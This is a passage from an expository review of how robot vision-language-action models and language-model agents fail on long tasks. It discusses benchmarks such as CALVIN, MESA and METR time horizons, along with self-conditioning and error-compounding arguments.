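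The kitchen task in Zeng and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a problem of choosing what to do next. The robot could do any four of several jobs, such as moving a kettle or flipping a light switch, in any order. When it looked after every action but remembered only two images, it sometimes approached the light switch, turned toward a stove knob halfway there and collided, though either job would have been a good choice. Policies with longer memories did as well or nearly as well when they looked after every action as when they took any larger number of actions between looks.

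## Robots on long tasks and new combinations of skills

The kitchen robot could do its four jobs in any order, but many household tasks have steps that only work in a certain sequence. For example, a robot that cooks a sweet potato in an air fryer has to open the air fryer before it can put the potato in.

Most systems that attempt such tasks today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network trained first on images and text, then on robot demonstrations. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot training is usually behavioral cloning, so a VLA can drift into unfamiliar states just as the kart did. Unlike the kart's policy, a VLA takes instructions, so researchers can recombine its skills by changing the instruction.

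### What each test changes

*CALVIN* (2021) introduced a simulated tabletop where a robot arm follows written instructions, such as pushing a block or closing a drawer. In its long test, the robot receives a chain of five instructions, and each task starts from the scene the last one left. The first failure ends the chain. The usual score is the average number of tasks completed per chain, over 1,000 chains. The test can use the same tabletop the robot trained on or, in a harder version, a new one.

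CALVIN's 34 tasks can form up to $34^5$ chains of five, or about 45 million, though many are physically impossible. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on 17,870 CALVIN demonstrations, which can cover only a tiny fraction of these chains. Nearly every chain is therefore new, but its tasks are familiar and the instructions give their order. The robot may encounter unfamiliar states only when it moves from one task to the next.

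LIBERO's Long suite tests long tasks that the demonstrations also cover. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes LIBERO as saturated because the best models now succeed more than 98% of the time. LIBERO-plus, a successor, repeats the tasks with changes to the lighting, textures, camera angle, sensor noise, object layout, wording or the robot's starting position. Ma and colleagues measured 80% on LIBERO-plus for a version of ABot-M0 trained only on the original LIBERO, which contradicts *MESA*'s claim that all current models score near zero on LIBERO's perturbed successors. LIBERO-plus does not test whether robots can combine familiar skills in a new order.

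BEHAVIOR-1K, the benchmark used in the BEHAVIOR household challenge, has 1,000 simulated activities and more than 9,000 objects. Many of the activities are long, but Wilcox and colleagues point out that the benchmark has no separate test sets for particular kinds of novelty. Its scores therefore mix the effects of length, unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar combinations.

MESA, from November 2026, is the only one of these benchmarks with a test set made of new compositions. Its 35 composite tasks combine parts the robot trained on separately. Some keep a familiar structure but pair objects in new ways, while others have a new structure, such as moving two objects in turn.

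| Test | System and date | Result | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, familiar tabletop | *Chain of World* (2026), March | 4.47 of 5 tasks | Order of tasks |
| CALVIN, familiar tabletop | ABot-M0, October 2026 | 3.63 of 5 tasks | Order of tasks |
| CALVIN, new tabletop | *Chain of World*, March 2026 | 4.21 of 5 tasks | Order of tasks and surroundings |
| LIBERO Long | ABot-M0, October 2026 | 92.0% | Little |
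| LIBERO-plus Long | ABot-M0, October 2026 | 75.5% | Conditions such as camera angle |
| MESA composite, one arm | π0.5, November 2026 | 46.7% | Combination of parts |
| MESA composite, two arms | π0.5, November 2026 | 37.5% | Combination of parts |

### Link by link through a chain

A CALVIN score may not show whether a robot gets worse as the chain goes on. Ma and colleagues list how many of the 1,000 chains had at least one task completed by ABot-M0, at least two, and so on. Dividing each count by the one before it gives the success rate on that task among the chains that reached it. The last column shows how many chains would get that far if the robot completed each task 90% of the time.

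| Link | Chains that reached it | Chains that completed it | Success rate of the link | Survivors at a constant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 889 | 88.9% | 900 |
| 2 | 889 | 798 | 89.8% | 810 |
| 3 | 798 | 721 | 90.4% | 729 |
| 4 | 721 | 646 | 89.6% | 656 |
| 5 | 646 | 571 | 88.4% | 590 |

ABot-M0's success rate on each task in the chain stays between 88.4% and 90.4%, and with this many attempts, chance alone could produce differences of that size. The average over all 4,054 attempts is 89.4%. If every task succeeded at exactly that rate, about 572 chains would finish, and 571 did. The fifth task was about as likely to succeed as the first, so ABot-M0 completed fewer long chains than short ones because long chains contain more tasks.

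Small improvements in the per-link success rate have a large effect over five links. If this rate were also constant in *Chain of World*, its score of 4.47 would correspond to about 96.3% per link, and about 83% of its chains would finish, compared with 57% for ABot-M0.

If the rate had fallen along the chain, errors might have been carrying over from one task to the next. For example, a robot might complete a task but leave its arm in an odd posture that makes the next task harder. Alternatively, later tasks might start from harder positions even when the earlier ones went perfectly, for example because the robot has correctly put a block in a drawer. Researchers could separate these explanations by having an expert perform the first four tasks and letting the policy attempt only the fifth. If the policy did better after the expert's work than after its own, its earlier behavior would be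 making the fifth task harder.

The flat rate does not rule out compounding errors. The test ends each chain at the first failure, so it does not measure what the policy would do in a scene it had already spoiled, and such situations account for most of the quadratic bound. Only chains with no earlier failures reach the fifth task, and this selection could hide a decline in the success rate. Errors could also compound within a single task, which can last up to 360 steps.

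Much of the difference between successful and failed chains came from one skill, pushing a block sideways. ABot-M0 succeeded in 46% of its attempts at this skill and 94% of its attempts at everything else. Sideways pushes made up about a tenth of the attempts but more than half of the failures. The robot succeeded in 31% of pushes to the right and 61% of pushes to the left. A lack of look-ahead probably doesn't explain this difference, since both directions require the same amount of it. Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether the demonstrations of the two directions differ in number or in the recorded movements. They also suggest that the robot may lose contact with the block while it executes eight actions without a new observation. No experiment has yet tested these explanations.

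### Compositions absent from training

For MESA, Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, on about 7,000 demonstrations for each of two simulated robots, covering 70 tasks for the one-armed robot and 57 for the two-armed one. On familiar tasks in new scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts with one arm and 68.7% with two. On the new compositions, these figures fell to 46.7% and 37.5%.

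Task length may explain some of the drop. If each new task combined two average familiar tasks that failed independently, the one-armed robot would succeed about 39% of the time and the two-armed robot about 47%. The one-armed robot did better than that and the two-armed robot did worse, so length alone explains the two-armed result less convincingly. This comparison is rough because not all of the new tasks are longer, and many of the familiar ones already have two parts, such as putting an object in a drawer and closing it.

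GPT-6.1-Sol, a large language model, provides another measure of how hard the compositions are, because all the tasks were new to it. The researchers had it control the two-armed robot through tool calls, without training it on any MESA demonstrations. Its success rate was 41.2% on the tasks that were familiar to π0.5 and 34.7% on the compositions. This suggests that the compositions are only somewhat harder in themselves, and that π0.5's larger drop is largely because they were new to it. However, GPT-6.1-Sol made only ten attempts per task and had different weaknesses from π0.5. It was good at picking up and placing objects (64%) but poor with drawers, doors and the like (13%).

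GPT-6.1-Sol reasoned between moves, with a typical delay 13 times as long as the simulated movement. It still did slightly worse on the compositions than π0.5, which doesn't reason between moves. This comparison doesn't show whether deliberation helps, because only π0.5 was trained on this robot.

Wilcox and colleagues also recorded when a robot completed a different task from the one requested. Their figures for the one-armed robot imply that π0.5 completed a wrong task in roughly 9% of attempts at familiar tasks and 11% of attempts at compositions. The share in which it completed no task rose much more, from about 28% to 43%. In those attempts, the robot may have misunderstood the instruction, moved clumsily or both.

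Adding more varied tasks to the training data didn't help. After ten demonstrations for each of 736 one-armed tasks were added, π0.5's success on compositions went from 46.7% to 45.6%, a change within the noise. But the extra tasks used the same verbs with different objects, so they probably added few new ways to join skills. The total amount of training also stayed the same, so the model trained less on the original demonstrations.

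### How the robots fail

RoboCasa's tabletop tasks use a simulated two-handed humanoid with 29 controllable joints. ABot-M0 succeeded in 47.8% of 1,200 attempts. In some of the recorded failures, the robot missed its grasp and continued until time ran out, or swept the object away. In one attempt, the hand stayed 20 to 30 centimeters from the object even though the joints followed their commands closely, so the error was probably in the commands. Ma and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to predict positions close to the current one, which is usually accurate because demonstrated movements are smooth. This would resemble the failure of the driving policy that kept repeating its last action. Missed grasps are rare in good demonstrations, so the natural remedy is to collect corrections from the policy's own failed attempts.

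Errors are also likely when a robot switches from one skill to the next, because it may be in an unfamiliar pose. The closest evidence comes from LIBERO-plus, where ABot-M0 succeeded in only 60.8% of attempts when the robot started in an altered pose, compared with 94.9% when only the lighting had changed. However, the pose changes may have been more severe than the lighting changes. On CALVIN, ABot-M0's flat success rate suggests that switching between skills caused little trouble. Where switching does cause failures, demonstrations that start from many poses, or corrections collected during whole chains of skills, should help more than further demonstrations of each skill on its own.

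A policy can also learn to ignore its instructions if the demonstrations always show the same behavior in a certain kind of scene. MESA's scenes always allow several tasks, so a policy can't infer the right one from the images. When Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 random instructions, it succeeded only when it guessed the right task. With the correct instructions, it often confused objects that look alike, such as tomatoes and apples. Training on scenes with several possible tasks could teach a policy to use its instructions, but telling similar objects apart requires better object recognition.

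Some policies lose track of what they have already done, like the robot that Zeng and colleagues saw repeatedly lining up a table leg. The remedy is to give them memory. *Variational Cognitive Memory Abstraction for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a memory system to a VLA and reports an average execution time of 12.9 seconds, compared with 21.2 seconds without it. Either less repetition or faster movements could explain the difference.

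### Practice on the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence has trained robots on their own successful and failed attempts, using a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). Recap starts with a VLA that has learned from demonstrations. Robots then attempt a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, people also correct the robot, as in human-gated DAgger.

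A second network, called the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If $V(o)$ is minus that number for observation $o$, and every step has a reward $r$ of $-1$, the advantage of an action at step $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

The advantage measures how much better the next $N$ steps went than the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 100 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80 more. The advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops a cup and the second prediction is 130, the advantage is $-40$. Attempts that end in failure receive a large penalty.

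The VLA then trains on all the data, with a short text input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot works on its own, the label is set to "positive", so the VLA produces the kind of action it learned to associate with that label. The value function, which evaluates outcomes, is used only during training. At run time, the VLA generates a text description of its next step and then the movements, without comparing alternatives.

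The test tasks were making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. At 50 commands per second, that allows 10,000 to 30,000 commands per attempt. For espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry.

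Some experiments used no human corrections. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts increased successes per hour by half. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly used 600 unaided and 360 corrected attempts per round. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second. Amin and colleagues did not separate the effects of corrections and unaided practice on that task.

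The way the policy learned from its attempts also mattered. On the T-shirt and shorts task, Recap did much better than two other reinforcement learning methods given the same data.

All of these results come from the company's own tests. The robots had practiced the long tasks, so the results do not show how well they would handle new combinations of skills. For practiced tasks, the results fit the diagnosis that missing data and feedback cause the failures, because failures decreased without any added search at run time.

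### A planner above the policy

Practice on known tasks does not teach a robot the order of steps in a task it has never seen. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence system that uses a separate high-level policy to choose the steps. This policy uses the scene, the overall task and its own earlier instructions to write the next instruction, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see a little later. A vision-language-action model (VLA) with about five billion parameters turns the instruction and the picture into movements. The system draws a new picture whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed.

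The high-level policy generates only one instruction and the image generator generates only one future, so this division of labor is not search, although it is often called planning.

According to the company, π0.7 could not perform an unfamiliar long task, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request. It did much better when a person told it what to do step by step. With this coaching, it could load and unload an air fryer and toast a bagel, though the company had collected no robot demonstrations of these tasks. The researchers then trained the high-level policy on the recorded instructions, without recording any new movements. On five unfamiliar tasks, the system performed about as well alone as with a person coaching it.

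In these tasks, the robot could already make most of the movements it needed but didn't know the order of the steps. Look-ahead seemed most useful for ordering the steps of a new composition, but the robot learned the order from examples. A person had already worked it out, just as a planner had worked out the moves for Super Mario Bros., so after training the order was no longer new to the high-level policy.

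The image generator mattered most when a task called for the opposite of what the training data showed. The company had collected demonstrations of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. π0.7 could follow the reverse instruction, but it needed the generated images to do so reliably. The images may have helped because they showed the goal before the robot acted. But the generator had also learned from web images and videos, so it added knowledge that the VLA's robot data lacked.

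Experiments with different training data suggest that variety helps. π0.7 did much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks when trained without the most varied fifth of its robot data than when trained without a random fifth. Removing the attempts that earlier policies had made during evaluations also made it worse at practiced tasks, mostly by slowing it down. In MESA, 736 additional tasks didn't help, but they were added during fine-tuning and only changed the objects, whereas π0.7 had variety in its main training data.

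π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. These are the company's own figures. The researchers admit that it is hard to know which tasks are new, because the training data is so varied that it may contain related skills. The 60–80% figures could therefore overstate how well the system handles new tasks.

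### What these comparisons can say about cause

π0.7 differs from its predecessors in its training data, prompts, use of generated pictures and several other ways. Its lead over them therefore cannot be credited to the high-level policy or to any other single change. Most comparisons between robot systems have this problem.

Two comparisons come closer to changing only the training. MESA includes two models with the same design, one of which, π0, had first trained on a large robot dataset. This earlier training helped with new compositions in the one-arm setting, where π0 succeeded in 27.5% of them and the other model in 17.7%. It made almost no difference with two arms, where the figures were 18.4% and 17.9%.

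Ma and colleagues tested two versions of a VLA called LingBot-VLA 2.0 on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The released version succeeded in 89.7% of 5,000 attempts. Their own version, which had the same design but was trained on about a tenth as many examples as the developers' recipe specifies, succeeded in 57.8%. The amount of data may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two versions also differed in batch size and possibly in other parts of their training.

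There is less evidence on choosing among actions at run time. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method that samples several actions and selects one. On a tabletop absent from training, it did better than the base policy at every position in CALVIN's chains. But selection is only one part of search, and this improvement could mean that the policy often produces a good action among its samples and needs only a way to avoid the bad ones.

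The coaching experiment with π0.7 comes closest to separating a lack of skill from a lack of planning, because the same VLA did much better once someone supplied the steps. To find out whether choosing those steps requires search, researchers would have to test the system on new tasks for which no coach had shown the order of steps. They could then compare a high-level policy trained on many other step orders with a planner that predicts and compares outcomes, using the same VLA for the movements in both.

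## Language-model agents on long tasks

Language models also take on long tasks, usually on a computer. A language-model agent runs in a loop, writing a command, reading the result, and then writing the next command, sometimes for hours.

The first stage of a language model's training closely resembles behavioral cloning. The model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. The training loss is the logarithmic loss from Foster and colleagues' theorem. During this training, the text so far always comes from the training data, but when the model writes an answer, more and more of that text is its own, including any mistakes. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, is a form of covariate shift.

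The model also has less information than the expert did. If a writer works out a sum on scratch paper and types only the result, the model has to predict the result without seeing the working.

Most current agents learn through reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own attempts, and the actions in the successful ones become more likely, so it trains on states that its own mistakes led to.

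Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives them more computation per decision. This can amount to search if the model writes down several options and compares where they would lead, but not if it only writes out the steps of an addition. Agents also get feedback from their tools. An error message shows that a program failed and often where. The kart's policy received no such signal when it steered badly.

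An agent's success or failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence about what a reactive imitator can do and about the limits of imitation. Experiments that remove or control these additions are more informative.

### The argument that errors multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known argument that language models cannot produce long, correct answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slides. Suppose each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

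$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability of making no error is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

In this formula, errors accumulate without compounding. If errors do compound, long answers could do worse than the formula predicts. Long answers could also do much better, because each of the formula's premises is doubtful.

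Errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads one question may make ten related mistakes in that answer and none in the next nine. It then averages one mistake per answer, the same as with independent errors at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, but 90% of its answers are correct instead of 37%. The error rate may also change during an answer.

The assumption that no mistake is recoverable matters most. If the model repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before they do any damage, its chance of success is about $(1-\varepsilon(1-r))^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $r = 0.99$, a 10,000-token answer succeeds about 90% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems, particularly those with a verifier, make independent and unrecoverable errors.

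*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum reply, attributes compounding errors to the training data rather than to predicting one token at a time. Ordinary text contains few examples of a language model's mistakes followed by corrections. The post considers having people write corrections into model outputs, but this would require an impossibly large dataset. Similarly, the kart's linear steering rule worked well once its training data included recoveries. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for this dataset because the model produces the mistakes itself and training favors the attempts that recover from them.

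### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's error rate changes over a long task. They wanted to measure execution (carrying out a plan) separately from planning (deciding what steps to take).

Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. The model therefore had all the knowledge and the plan it needed. It did not have to choose between actions or compare their outcomes, so a failure could not come from a lack of search.

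Sinha and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model's last answer was 40 and the next value is 7, 47 counts as a correct turn even if the true total is 52. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

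The first experiment tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each turn involved one word, and the models wrote out no reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

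The models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total without looking anything up. Looking up values while keeping a running total was harder still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in keeping track of the current state while doing something else.

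### Mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets long, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers in the history increased. The conversation length was the same in each case, so the errors caused the additional loss. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and it resembles the driving policy that kept braking because its previous action was one of its inputs.

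Larger models handled longer tasks better, but scale did not reduce self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may happen because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums may be most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models may be better at picking up that pattern.

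Versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely text, or because the system removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have led them to treat each turn afresh. Prompting other models, which lacked this training, to write out their steps did not stop errors in the history from making them less accurate.

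The researchers also tried remedies that needed no training. Removing older turns from the conversation helped, though this works only if the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, because the checking filled up the conversation and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one helped only slightly when it used about as many tokens as written reasoning.

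Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values at once. Among the reasoning models of the time, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The extra computation at run time helped a lot, but this is not evidence of search, because adding 2,176 numbers takes many steps in a row without requiring the model to compare alternatives.

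Keeping a running total is far simpler than an agent's usual work, where several plans may be equally good and many mistakes are easy to undo. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because an agent may repeat a failed action for reasons other than having seen itself fail, and nobody tested this by changing the history in these cases.

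### Training on the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation is a close counterpart of DAgger for language models. A smaller model, the student, writes an answer. A larger model, the teacher, then computes its own probability for each possible next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

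A person or a stronger model can also take over partway through an agent's failing attempt, as in human-gated DAgger, and the agent can then train on the corrected part. Both methods depend on an expert that can act correctly after the agent's mistake. Self-conditioning could be a problem because if a teacher becomes less accurate after reading mistakes, its corrections will be least accurate in the states where the student most needs help.

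Reinforcement learning doesn't require such an expert, but it usually provides only one score for a whole attempt. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied whether this is enough to teach a model to handle longer tasks. They linked grade-school math problems into chains in which each answer supplied a number for the next problem, so a wage from the first might set the price of a wallet in the second. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote out its reasoning and got credit only if the final answer was right.

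The first row of the table shows the accuracy predicted from the model's accuracy on single problems, assuming errors are independent. The other rows show measured accuracy.

| | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from independent errors | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% |
| Before the new training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| After practice on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
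| After practice on chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| After practice on gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Before training, the model solved chains of two problems about half as often as it would have if its errors were independent. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to skills that single problems do not require, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The chains may also contain more unusual numbers than the original problems, which would make their later parts harder even for a model that tracked intermediate results perfectly.

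Practice on single problems raised single-problem accuracy the most but barely changed accuracy on chains. Practice on gradually longer chains helped at every length, including lengths absent from training. For example, accuracy on chains of six rose from zero to 3.5%. The model's design stayed the same throughout, and no outside code searched through answers. If errors were independent, the trained model's 86% accuracy on single problems would give 47% on chains of five, but it achieved only 9.8%.

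Training only on the longest chains failed because the model got too little feedback. A model that completes each step 60% of the time finishes a ten-step chain in only 0.6% of its attempts, so a batch of 100 attempts will often contain no success to learn from. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the number of attempts needed for a useful training step grows exponentially with chain length if the model starts with full-length chains, but only linearly if it masters shorter chains first. Grading each step separately would have a similar benefit, which is part of the appeal of methods like on-policy distillation.

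The gains carried over to some other tests. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic problems, but it fell slightly on geometry.

### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls with task length on more realistic work, mainly software engineering. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

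Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with every additional period of length $T_{50}$, like the amount of a radioactive material:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Solving $S(t) = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $0.322\,T_{50}$, about a third of the 50% horizon. $S(t)$ is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons across models, a wider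 gap than the formula predicts.

A constant failure rate is a much worse fit for Claude Opus 4.5, which was measured on METR's older set of tasks. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum thread that reproduces METR's statement, gives a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore did better on long tasks, or worse on short ones, than it would have with a constant failure rate.

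This comparison alone does not rule out a constant rate, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. If the true value were 109 minutes, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the reported figure.

The pattern across many models is stronger evidence. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls as a task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically around 0.6, while people attempting the same tasks had a $k$ of about 0.37.

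On this curve, the 80% horizon is $0.322^{1/k}$ times the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, it gives the following values.

| Assumption | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | 93 minutes |
| Typical AI model ($k = 0.6$) | 44 minutes |
| People in METR's data ($k = 0.37$) | 14 minutes |
| METR's figure for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes |

METR's figure is between the values for a typical model and for people. But when the researcher fitted the curve directly to Opus 4.5's results, the model's $k$ was similar to that of other models. Ord finds this puzzling and suspects noise. He also notes that we can't tell from the data which curve is right for very short or very long tasks. The task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the curve with $k$ than on METR's.

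### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A failure rate that falls with task length doesn't necessarily mean that agents get more reliable as they work. As Ord pointed out in 2025, it can also appear when the failure rate stays constant throughout each task. Suppose that at every task length, an agent finds 40% of tasks hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% easy, with a half-life of 18 hours.

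- On tasks of 27 minutes, the agent succeeds at 54% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall.
- On tasks of 289 minutes, it succeeds at almost none of the hard ones and 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall.

These two half-lives reproduce METR's figures for Opus 4.5, although the agent never becomes more reliable during a task. The overall failure rate falls only because almost all successes on long tasks come from the easy kind of task.

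The actual tasks were similarly mixed. According to a comment in the forum thread, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, many of which were about cybersecurity, but on about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. Only 14 tasks lasted one to four hours. The kind of task may therefore have mattered more than its length. People's results may have a similar explanation, since they combine attempts by stronger and weaker workers.

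These curves also cannot show whether errors compound within a task, because each attempt is recorded only as a success or a failure. An agent might fail a four-hour task because of one fatal mistake in the first minute or a long series of mistakes that each led to the next. Even if self-conditioning made the failure rate rise during every attempt, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the rate appear to fall in the overall curve. To measure compounding, researchers would have to examine what happens during attempts, for example by having agents take over from an expert partway, as with CALVIN's chains.

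### Horizons in 2026

METR has had to add longer tasks to its tests as models have improved. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on tasks of this range. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

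In a further METR update published on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again warn that progress is becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time of the horizon at roughly 3.6 months. It was about seven months in METR's original paper, which covered 2019 to 2025.

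These results refute any version of the $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ argument that puts a low, fixed limit on how long a task language models can complete. They are consistent with the formula itself, which predicts that models can complete longer tasks as $\varepsilon$ falls. Sinha and colleagues calculate that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

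The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly well defined, and a program can usually check the result. METR's original paper found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. The November update included some open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR employees judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

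*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. It bases this on data about OpenAI's internal use of AI.

### Rival explanations of failure on long tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks partly because there are more steps and each step can fail, but this cannot explain the results of the controlled experiments. In the running-total task, the error rate rose although every turn was the same. In the chains of math problems, accuracy fell much faster than expected from accuracy on the separate problems.

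Mistakes in the model's own history explain some of the rise, and this explanation has the best causal evidence, which comes from the experiment that injected errors. But the reasoning models in that experiment were not affected, so such mistakes may explain less about current agents. Even an agent that has made no mistakes may, after hours of work, be in a situation unlike anything in its training, because few training attempts ran that long.

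Some long tasks may also be hard because they depend on specialist knowledge or on decisions about how to spend limited time, such as when to abandon an approach that isn't working. An agent that keeps trying a failed approach could be self-conditioning, or it might never have learned a better strategy. The records of failed shopping attempts are consistent with both explanations.

Failures of judgment are the hardest to assign to one of the two diagnoses. An agent choosing a research direction would benefit from comparing where each option leads, so failure here might come from a lack of search. But reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to such choices, because success is difficult to define or takes months to confirm. Models therefore get little graded practice at the decisions for which look-ahead seems most useful.

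## Experiments that separate missing search from missing data

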